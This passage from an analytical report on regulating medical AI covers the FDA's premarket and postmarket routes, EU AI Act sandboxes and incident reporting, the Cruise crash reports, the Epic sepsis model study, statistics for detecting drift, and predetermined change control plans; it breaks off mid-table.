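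The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) recognised "legitimate challenges" in the current system but opposed the petition's proposed exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor rejected it. The college reported its members' fear that many exempt products would arrive at once, faster than the FDA could find and correct problems. It also noted that the public would lose the 510(k) summaries, which are prospective buyers' main source of information about these products.

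The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, opened a programme called the AI Airlock in 2024. Companies bring products that existing rules handle badly, and the regulator works with them, the health service and independent assessors to determine what evidence would be convincing. In the first round, for example, Philips brought software that drafts the summary of a radiology report. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product, which must still go through the normal assessment.

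Sandboxes under the EU AI Act have more legal weight. A national authority agrees a plan with the developer, supervises the development and testing, and can stop the work if it finds serious risks that the developer can't reduce. If the developer follows the plan in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaching the Act, but the developer remains liable for injuries. The developer can later use the authority's report as evidence in a conformity assessment. The Act also allows developers to test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months with one extension of the same length. The authority must approve the plan, the people involved must normally consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last requirement suits a program that ranks job applicants better than one that controls a machine at speed.

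| Route | Faster review | Smaller study | Evidence postponed | No review before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough designation | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| TEMPO | No | No | Yes | Yes, during the pilot |
| Radiology petition (refused) | No | Maker decides | In part | Yes |
| AI Airlock | No | No | No | No |
| EU sandbox | Perhaps, later | No | No | For supervised tests only |
| EU real-world testing | No | No | No | For approved tests only |

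### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitored the product more closely afterwards, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Testing can't remove all uncertainty about such open-ended products, so the FDA has to decide how much to accept.

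Four months earlier, the FDA had denied a petition to let radiology companies replace 510(k) review with monitoring. The petition would have let them release a product before the FDA had seen either it or the monitoring plan. The August idea is compatible with that denial because the FDA would presumably examine both before release and could reject a weak plan.

Lenz recalls earlier FDA guidance that allowed the agency to authorise a device with open questions about its effectiveness and rely on postmarket data to answer them. In her experience, the device centre has been reluctant to do so.

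To see when releasing on less evidence is worthwhile, suppose the insulin assistant would serve 100,000 patients a year for five years. On current evidence, there is an 80% chance that it prevents 200 severe episodes of low blood sugar a year and a 20% chance that it causes 500 extra ones. A two-year trial would show which is true.

If the FDA waits for the trial, a good assistant has three years of use left and a bad one never reaches the market. The average benefit is 0.8 × 200 × 3, or 480 episodes prevented. If the FDA releases the assistant now and removes a bad one after T years, the average benefit is

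0.8 × 200 × 5 − 0.2 × 500 × T = 800 − 100T

If the trial finishes on time and the FDA acts at once, T is 2 and the benefit is 600, which is better than waiting. If nobody ever removes a bad assistant, T is 5 and the benefit is 300, which is worse than waiting. The break-even point is 3.2 years, so early release is better only if the regulator gets an answer and acts on it before then.

The starting estimate also matters. If the assistant has only a 60% chance of being good, waiting prevents 360 episodes on average and early release prevents 600 − 200T. Early release then prevents more episodes only if the FDA removes a bad assistant within 1.2 years, well before the trial ends, so the FDA should wait.

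These calculations also assume that someone can tell a bad assistant from a good one. Suppose 2% of these patients have a severe episode in an ordinary year, and the bad assistant would raise that to 2.5%. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect an average of 2.5 episodes a year instead of 2, and would not notice the difference. A randomised comparison would need to follow about 14,000 patients in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So a promise to "monitor closely" may be worth little unless it includes a comparison group.

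### What the affected groups want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Many of the arguments had already come up in the dispute over radiology, and they are mostly about who would do the monitoring, who would pay for it and whether the FDA could enforce it.

Manufacturers argue that delay also harms patients, but adverse event reports don't capture cancers that an unavailable product would have caught. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai points to tools already in routine use in Britain, Australia and Europe, and asks the FDA to accept more of the data they produce. The company also wants tests of the software alone to replace many of the costly reader studies. It says makers often remove findings from their products to satisfy the FDA, and that the agency keeps no record of what patients lose as a result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's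 *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to match its requirements to a product's actual risk, taking into account the product's safeguards and postmarket controls. The Chamber also asks for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough evidence.

This argument is most convincing when the developer would learn little from further testing before release. It doesn't apply to a company that skipped a test it could have run in a month. Not all companies want lighter rules, either. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of regulations, or bad actors followed by a hasty reaction.

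Clinicians fear that if the FDA accepts less premarket evidence in exchange for more postmarket monitoring, they will have to do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. In its comments on the radiology petition, the American College of Radiology said that practices receive no dedicated payment for checking or monitoring AI. Large hospitals might cover the cost themselves, but most practices would have to rely on the maker's assurances. The American Hospital Association has also told the FDA that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for this work, according to 24x7.

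If hospitals can't afford to monitor a product, the FDA will have accepted more uncertainty and received nothing in return. Makers could pay instead, but then each would be collecting the evidence against its own product. The college proposes an independent national registry that compares performance across sites. Makers would sell exempt products only to sites that agree by contract to take part. The college runs such a registry itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the proposal addresses both the cost to small practices and the maker's conflict of interest.

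Patients have the most to lose if a product is released too early or too late. Someone whose illness has no good treatment may reasonably accept more uncertainty than someone with a safe alternative, but neither can make an informed choice unless the label mentions the missing evidence. Groups outside the industry generally told MedTech Dive that they supported more postmarket monitoring. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The proposed trade of less premarket evidence for more postmarket monitoring wouldn't achieve this, because it covers only products that count as medical devices. Patients waiting for the regulated assistant can already ask a general chatbot about insulin, and the FDA neither reviews that chatbot before release nor monitors it afterward.

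The lawyers and regulatory specialists mainly worry about whether the FDA could hold a maker to its promise. Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal authority for the postmarket part of its ideas. She also suggests that if the FDA accepts the trade for generative AI, it might accept it for other devices too. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report how their products change. Covington thinks the FDA may be open to letting makers do some of the work of meeting its existing standard after release. If so, a maker that never did the postponed work would be selling a product that had not met the standard.

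### How often promised studies arrive

The FDA has allowed some drugs to be sold on less evidence since 1992, when it created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if it then runs a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. This route has helped patients by getting them early HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib sooner.

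The confirmatory trials have often been late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 104 drug applications with accelerated approval whose confirmatory trials were incomplete. For 35 of them (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

The results that did arrive have been mixed. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (JAMA, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 29 had regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period, but that would still be slightly too slow for the insulin assistant in the example.

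A product can stay on sale for years after a negative trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found that it didn't work, and the agency proposed to withdraw it in 2020. The company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a quicker withdrawal procedure and let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

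The FDA can also order makers of certain higher-risk devices to run studies after release. Between May 2008 and February 2015 it ordered 392 such studies, and the US Government Accountability Office found that 88% were inactive by the end of that period. Makers had merged some studies and stopped selling some of the devices, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored most of the orders. In January 2012, for example, the FDA sent 131 orders to 34 makers of surgical mesh for prolapse, a condition in which organs drop into the vagina. Most stopped selling the mesh instead of doing the studies. The agency stopped the last sales for this use in 2019, when the remaining makers' evidence didn't satisfy it. The orders pushed a doubtful product off the market, but surgeons had been implanting it for about a decade before the FDA sent the orders.

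This should go better with software in some ways, because a maker can log every output and switch off a bad program in a day, whereas a surgeon may never be able to remove all of a mesh. But logging won't make companies run trials sooner or regulators act faster, and slowness in doing those things caused most of the delays in the drug record.

### Terms for a sound bargain

A regulator should first ask whether only real use can provide the missing evidence. Real use is probably needed to learn how patients respond to an insulin recommendation after three months at home. But the developer can test whether the assistant confuses two units of measurement before release, at almost no risk to anyone.

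The confirmatory study should already be enrolling patients when the product goes on sale, because patients who can buy the assistant have little reason to join a trial that might assign them to ordinary care. The protocol should also set the completion date and the result that would count as failure, so that the maker can't redefine success later.

Limiting how many people use a system is the best protection against a wrong guess. Suppose the FDA allowed the insulin assistant to reach only 25,000 patients a year until the two-year trial ended. A bad assistant would then cause 250 extra episodes instead of 1,000. A good assistant would reach patients more slowly, which lowers the average benefit from 600 episodes prevented to 510, but that is still more than the 480 from waiting. The limit can't be much lower, or there would be too few patients to compare. The maker would also have a strong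 reason to finish the trial, since most of its sales would come afterwards.

The permission should expire on a fixed date unless the maker delivers the results. Ordinarily, a company faces no penalty for a late study, and the regulator must gather the evidence and the will to act. With automatic expiry, a company that delays loses its permission to sell the product. European drug law has a version of this, in which a conditional authorisation lasts one year and the company must apply to renew it. Expiry can hurt patients who are doing well on the product, so a regulator may need to let them continue while barring new patients. But if it grants extensions freely, companies will learn to expect them.

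Buyers and patients also need to know that the permission is provisional. The American College of Radiology asked for public summaries of each exempt product's monitoring plan and results, available before a hospital signs a contract. Such summaries would make sense for any product that a regulator allows on the market with incomplete evidence.

The FDA can already set some of these terms for a device that goes through PMA, because it can require studies as a condition of approval and withdraw the approval if the maker doesn't complete them. But nearly all AI devices go through the 510(k) process, where the agency has no general power to issue a clearance that expires. Congress would probably have to give the FDA that power before it could offer this trade to most makers of medical AI and enforce it.

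## How is a system monitored after release?

Regulators learn that a product is failing in two main ways: from reports that it hurt someone or broke down, and from regular measurements of its performance. The law relies mainly on reports, which work fairly well when the failure is a visible event such as a car crash, but badly when it is a missed diagnosis.

### Who must report, and how soon

In the United States, the maker of a medical device has most of the responsibility for reporting problems. It must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way that could do so if the malfunction happened again. Hospitals report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, but they normally report serious injuries only to the maker. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals don't have to report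 malfunctions, and the rules for hospitals don't cover doctors' offices. If the insulin assistant recommended 42 units instead of 22 and the patient noticed in time, the FDA would probably hear about it only if the patient complained to the developer and the developer decided that the complaint was reportable.

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them, according to RAPS. A study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues, also covered by RAPS, found that of about 4.4 million first reports from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, 71% arrived within the normal 30 days and 9% took more than six months. Most of the rest lacked usable dates. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database for all the products it regulates and planned to move MAUDE into it by the end of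 May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) predicts that the change will make device reports easier to search and compare. The change does not alter reporting duties.

The FDA can also order a maker to collect data, as it did with surgical mesh. Section 522 of the main US food and drug law allows this for a class II or III device if, for example, its failure would probably have serious health consequences. A stroke alert or an automatic insulin controller would probably qualify. The FDA normally can't require more than three years of surveillance unless the maker agrees. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, note that the agency considers its authority to order surveillance limited and has too few resources to do much more of it.

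The EU AI Act requires both ongoing monitoring and incident reporting. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must write a monitoring plan before release, then collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them. It must also tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, which is a sensible rule because companies can change software quickly.

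Medical devices are a partial exception to Article 73. If an AI device kills a patient, its maker reports the death under European device law, which has similar deadlines. The maker uses the AI Act's channel only to report breaches of fundamental rights. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the Act's postponed duties for those systems start.

Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated driving systems to report crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. The rule also covers the more serious crashes of cars with driver assistance.

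| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device reports | Makers, importers, hospitals | Possible role in a death or serious injury; for makers, also dangerous malfunctions | Makers: 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases. Hospitals: 10 working days | Inspect, warn users, order a recall |
| Section 522 | Maker | An FDA order | Plan within 30 days, study under way within 15 months | Seek fines or seize the product |
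| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | Order a correction, restrict or withdraw the system |
| US crash reports | Makers and operators | A crash with the automation on shortly before | Since June 2025, 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor ones | Investigate, fine, require a recall |

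### The Cruise crash

All these channels depend on a company to describe its own product's failure. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

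NHTSA's order then required one report within a day and a fuller one after ten days. Cruise filed both without mentioning the dragging. Its staff also didn't mention it when they showed regulators a video in meetings the day after the crash. Cruise said it had played the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen the video only up to the car's first stop, and had learned about the rest from another government agency.

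The reports omitted that the car pulled over after hitting the person, which was the part that mattered most for safety. A careful human driver might also have hit a person who was suddenly thrown in front of the car. But the software caused the car to pull over, and the same thing could have happened with any car in the fleet. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the problem. A regulator who had read only the first two reports would have had no reason to ask for that recall.

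California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also admitted in a criminal case to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

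Reporting eventually worked, and the penalties gave other companies a reason to be frank. But this was an easy case because there was an injured woman, emergency crews at the scene and a video of the whole event. Failures of medical software seldom produce such evidence.

### Why nobody reports a missed diagnosis

The sensitivity of stroke-detection software could fall from 88% to 78% without anyone filing a report. Suppose the software sends no alert for a patient whose scan shows a blocked artery. A radiologist finds the blockage 50 minutes later, and the patient survives with a weak right arm. The staff may not realise that the software failed, because it also sends no alert when there is no blockage. If they do realise, they can't tell whether faster treatment would have prevented the weakness. The maker has also told buyers that the software misses about 12 blockages in 100, so a single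 miss looks like normal performance. Probably nobody files a report, and the same could happen with every other missed patient.

Injuries involving medical devices were poorly reported long before AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes this to staff who don't connect an injury with a device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people usually don't report. AI makes the connection harder to notice because a wrong answer from software usually looks just like a right one.

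The FDA's MAUDE database has fields for a device's lot number, its expiry date and whether a single-use item was reprocessed, but none specifically for its software version. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that the reporting form offers only malfunction, injury or death as categories. It suggested adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and a hospital's patients. These fields would help analysts sort the reports they receive, but they wouldn't bring in reports of cases that now go unreported.

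Hospitals often don't know how well their AI tools perform. In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, published a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small, and the tool respondents encountered most often, software that writes consultation notes, usually falls outside FDA review, but the respondents would be expected to know whether their AI tools had made errors.

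### What the MAUDE reports contain

Researchers searching MAUDE for AI failures have found few reports and little detail. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports on all devices from 2015 to 2019. Only 215, about one in 24,000, concerned products with codes for stand-alone medical software.

A later study, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked reports to AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. It found 943 reports for more than 800 devices. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so most devices had none. The lack of reports can't mean that these devices never failed, since even a stroke alert that works as its maker promised misses some blockages.

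Lyell, Wang and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2023) read 266 reports on machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. Sixteen percent described actual harm to a patient. In 82%, problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to the event. Problems with how people used the device made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to involve harm, which fits the FDA's concern about misuse of the stroke alerts.

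Handley and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices to judge whether the AI itself might have been involved. They concluded that it might have been in 108 of them (25%), while another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. Even when a clinician files a report, then, the regulator often can't determine whether the algorithm was involved.

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's reports to estimate failure rates, follow them over time or compare devices, because many events go unreported and the database doesn't record how often people use each product. A device with 50 reports may be more dangerous than one with none, or it may just have more users and a maker that reports problems more diligently. The reports are best for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought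 of, since one well-described case can be enough.

### An outside check on a sepsis model

Researchers discovered the best-known failure of a hospital algorithm by measuring its performance directly. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, had built a model into its software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, though the FDA hadn't reviewed it and Epic didn't publish how it worked.

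Wong and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) applied the model to records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers used separate clinical criteria to decide who had sepsis, and counted only scores from before the sepsis began.

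Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%. It also added little to what clinicians already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but the researchers found 0.63.

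Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A lower threshold would have caught more cases and set off more false alarms, but it wouldn't have raised the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A better objection is that the study covered only one hospital system and that experts define sepsis in different ways. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

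The timing of predictions can also make a failing model look good. Kamran and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2024) tested the same model and found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 when they counted just those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests, the orders enter the record and the model can raise the patient's risk score in response. A hospital that counted every alert on a septic patient as a success would therefore be counting cases its doctors had already recognized.

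### Watching performance directly

A monitoring programme can measure a system's inputs, its outputs, and how often the outputs are right. Inputs and outputs are easy to check, but only measuring accuracy shows whether patients are getting wrong answers.

A hospital checks for input drift by comparing this month's inputs with those from the original test. For a stroke program, it might track the patients' ages, the thickness of the scan slices and the brightness of the dye. The effect of a new scanner on these measurements would show up within days, before anyone knew whether it affected the program's accuracy. Often it won't, so a hospital that investigates every change will waste a lot of time. The check also can't detect a change in what counts as the right answer, such as when doctors begin to treat clots in smaller arteries, because the scans look the same as before.

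Outputs are just as easy to count, but the total may barely change when performance gets much worse. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people a month, 100 of whom have a blockage, and the software catches 90% of blockages and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. It sends 180 alerts. If it starts catching only 80% of blockages, it misses 20 a month instead of 10, but still sends 170 alerts. The monthly total typically varies by about 12 through chance alone, so the drop would not stand out.

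To measure how often the output is right, someone must find the right answer, which engineers call the ground truth. A radiologist's reading reveals a missed stroke within hours, but a cancer that a mammography program missed may not be found for a year or two. Until then, a program that has started to miss more cancers will seem as accurate as before. Hospitals also tend to investigate the patients the software flags and send the others home, so they find its false alarms much more easily than its misses.

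A hospital can estimate how many cases the software misses by having experts recheck a random sample of those it did not flag. In the example above, 10 of the 820 unflagged scans contain a missed blockage. An expert who rereads 100 of them would find about one miss before the decline and about two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At five minutes a scan, rereading 100 scans would take more than eight hours. Programmes can improve on this by sampling more heavily from cases that fell just short of triggering an alert.

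A language model could do some of this reading more cheaply. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA research contract to test, on 1 million exams, whether a "jury" of language models can judge AI-written radiology reports. The contract works out to about $1.29 an exam. But the models on the jury might miss the same errors as the model that wrote the report, so radiologists would still have to check a sample of their judgments.

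Repeated benchmarking means running the system again on a fixed set of test cases. It can quickly show that the software has changed, for instance because a supplier replaced the underlying language model. It can't detect changes in a hospital's patients or equipment, since the test cases stay the same. If the software hasn't changed and always gives the same output for the same input, it will get the same score every time, even if it fails on images from a new scanner.

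Researchers are developing better monitoring tools. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes an agency programme to detect changes in inputs, monitor outputs and find the causes of a decline in performance. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, funds PRECISE-AI, a project to help keep devices accurate in use. According to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*, devices can perform worse because of changes in clinical practice, data collection, patients or a hospital's computer systems. A hospital controls some of these changes, and the device's maker may never hear about them.

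### How long a decline goes unnoticed

Suppose a large stroke centre confirms 50 blockages a month and counts how many the software missed. At a sensitivity of 90%, the centre expects 5 misses. One month the sensitivity drops to 80%, and the expected number doubles to 10. Because the actual count varies by chance, the centre sets a threshold and investigates any month with 12 or more misses.

The number of misses follows a binomial distribution. With 50 cases and a 20% chance of missing each one, the probability of 12 or more misses is

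P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − P(X ≤ 11) ≈ 0.29

The chance of an alarm is about 29% a month, so the average wait is 1/0.29, or about three and a half months. There is a 13% chance that the alarm hasn't gone off after six months. The software misses five extra patients a month, or about 17 on average before the alarm goes off.

A lower threshold would set off the alarm sooner. If the threshold were 9 misses, the chance of an alarm each month would rise to 69% and the average wait would fall to about six weeks. But a healthy program would also set off the alarm in 6% of months, compared with about once in 26 years at a threshold of 12 misses. A hospital with ten healthy programs would have a false alarm about every seven weeks, and its staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

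Hospitals can avoid much of this trade-off by pooling their counts. In the table below, the sensitivity has fallen to 80% at every hospital in the pool, and each threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 0.3% a month or less.

| Hospitals | Confirmed cases a month | Misses that set off the alarm | Monthly chance of detection | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12 | 29% | 3.5 months |
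| 3 | 150 | 27 | 76% | 1.3 months |
| 10 | 500 | 70 | Over 99% | 1 month |

Ten hospitals that pooled their cases would nearly always detect the decline at the first monthly count, and they could count weekly to detect it sooner. Pooling helps small hospitals most. A hospital that confirms only 5 blockages a month would need ten months to collect 50 cases, so under the first rule it would take almost three years on average to detect the same decline alone.

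Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only one site. If sensitivity falls at one of the ten hospitals, perhaps because it bought a new scanner, the expected number of misses across the pool rises only from 50 to 55. The chance of reaching 70 is then about 2% a month, and the average wait is nearly four years. That hospital would detect the problem sooner from its own count. A shared registry therefore has to compare hospitals as well as add up their results.

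Detection could take longer than in this example, which assumes that the hospital immediately learns the right answer in every case and that sensitivity was exactly 90% to begin with. If the answers took a year to arrive, as they might in cancer screening, the average delay would be more than 15 months. On the other hand, the monthly rule ignores evidence from earlier months. Ten misses in each of three successive months should raise suspicion, even though none of those months reaches 12. Methods that carry evidence forward, such as the cumulative sum charts that factories use, would usually detect this kind of decline sooner.

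### Who pays, and who sees the data

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the request was not guidance, so it created no new duties. The agency's digital health advisers had discussed the subject in November 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

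Device companies mostly thought they already had suitable procedures. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes replies that cite the quality rules every maker follows, which cover complaints, customer feedback and corrections. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, agreed that drift was worth monitoring but wanted to do it within those rules, which would avoid a second set of paperwork. But a complaint system receives only problems that somebody has noticed, so it would not have detected the stroke program's five extra misses a month unless a hospital had been counting.

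The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, suggested that the FDA require manufacturers to monitor their devices, retesting some occasionally and tracking others continuously. The American College of Radiology stressed that each site should test a product locally before relying on it. AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, asked for continuous monitoring and for institutions to share their data, according to its *Washington Download* (2025).

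The hospital has the patients' records, including the eventual diagnosis, while the maker knows how the software works and can compare results across customers, so each needs the other's information. If makers pay for monitoring, they can spread the cost across all buyers through the price, but they are collecting the evidence against their own products. If hospitals pay, each will see only its own cases.

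Coleman and Pencina propose to save money by monitoring fewer devices. Coleman works at the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health. They would focus on devices that could meaningfully harm patients and that can give different outputs for identical inputs, whether moments or months apart. If a device's outputs vary because it adapts to new data, the maker's original test set would be run again, often at first and then less often as the device proves stable. If they vary because the model has built-in randomness, hospitals would record its errors and near misses during use. All other devices would stay under the ordinary safety rules.

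Potential harm and exposure to changing conditions would be better criteria for extra monitoring than inconsistent output, which could count as one further reason for concern. The proposal would catch a language model that gives a patient 22 units on Monday and 42 on Tuesday for the same readings, and it would take little work because the test cases already have confirmed answers. But it would miss devices that are consistently wrong. A stroke program that measures the dye in an artery and applies a fixed threshold gives the same output every time for the same scan. If a new scanner makes the dye look fainter, the program will be consistently wrong and still escape the extra monitoring, even though its sensitivity might have fallen further than that of a language model whose wording varies harmlessly from day to day.

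Coleman and Pencina's idea for sharing data is stronger. Hospitals that use the same device would send anonymised totals to a common registry, which could alert the FDA, the maker and the other hospitals. This wouldn't give makers access to patients' records or hospitals access to the program's code. The registry would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join because an undetected fault could lead to expensive lawsuits. A company's lawyers might conclude, however, that a detailed record of faults would also lead to lawsuits.

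They also suggest that a supplier of electronic health records could run the registry, since it already handles the data. The problem is that a supplier could end up monitoring its own product, as Epic would have done with the sepsis model. The proposal also does not make the results public, so patients and hospitals considering buying the device would still have no independent figures.

### The contract with ECRI

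In late 2026 the FDA hired an outside organisation, ECRI, to build something closer to a public system for monitoring how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work two weeks earlier at a conference in Las Vegas. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was looking for US hospitals to help develop the method, but gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals.

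*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an advisory group of hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and that ECRI will publish independent evaluations and interactive dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028.

The plan addresses several weaknesses of the present system. ECRI doesn't make the devices, the public would see the results, and with FDA funding, small hospitals might not have to pay for the analysis. The dashboards will be less useful if most of the hospitals that join are large teaching hospitals with their own data scientists, because those hospitals already monitor their devices. The system will also need confirmed diagnoses, including for patients the software didn't flag, or it will miss the same errors that MAUDE does.

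The contract covers building a system but gives the FDA no new power to act on what the system finds. The hospital will usually have to respond first to an alarm. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before they buy a product, who may override it, who may suspend it across a department and who decides that it is safe to switch on again. He also doubted that a clinician's quick glance at an X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often such glances catch an error. If the stroke centre in the example took two months to decide who should turn the software off, it would miss about ten more patients than if the software were working properly.

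## How can an approved system change?

A regulator approves one version of a product, but a software maker will usually want to replace it before long. The maker of a stroke alert might find a bug, collect better training data or need to support a new scanner. Under US rules, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must apply again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and before any major change in intended use. For a device with premarket approval, almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the approval. The maker handles smaller changes itself and keeps a record of them.

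These rules work well enough for a pacemaker that engineers redesign every few years, but they are awkward for AI. Retraining can alter many of a model's outputs at once, and a model that keeps learning in use can change without anyone deciding to change it.

The FDA can authorise changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker describes future changes in its application, along with the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. Covington dates the first plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the main US food and drug law. As the FDA pointed out in a 2025 webinar, the section covers every type of device, so a maker could also write a plan for a device without AI.

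### What goes into a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The guidance, which FDA reissued in August 2025, isn't binding.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the algorithm" would not be enough. The maker also states how often updates will come, whether the software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that makers limit how much these can change the software. Separate versions might suit each hospital better, but a shared registry could no longer pool the hospitals' results as if they all used one program.

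In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The protocol also includes the pass marks for the tests, and if a retrained model misses them, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The FDA also asks whether the maker can return users to an earlier version, and whether an update could noticeably change a patient's results. If a program measures a skin lesion at 8 millimetres in March and 10 in June, the doctor needs to know whether the lesion grew or an update changed the measurement.

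The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. For example, one update to a stroke alert might lower the alert threshold, and another might add a scanner with noisier images. Each might cause a tolerable number of extra false alarms, but together they might cause so many that staff ignore the alerts.

Suitable changes include better performance on the same kind of data, new sources of that data, and tuning for a subgroup of the patients already covered. By law, the device must keep its intended use. The FDA generally also wants no change to its indications for use, the label's statement of which condition and patients the device is for. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, considers the FDA's guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for these plans, according to BioWorld's *AdvaMed AI policy document criticizes FDA's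 AI PCCP guidance*. The FDA does go further than the statute on indications, but this is sensible because it can rarely judge in advance whether a device will be safe for a new group of patients.

The FDA illustrates the limits with imaginary devices:

| Device | Change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|
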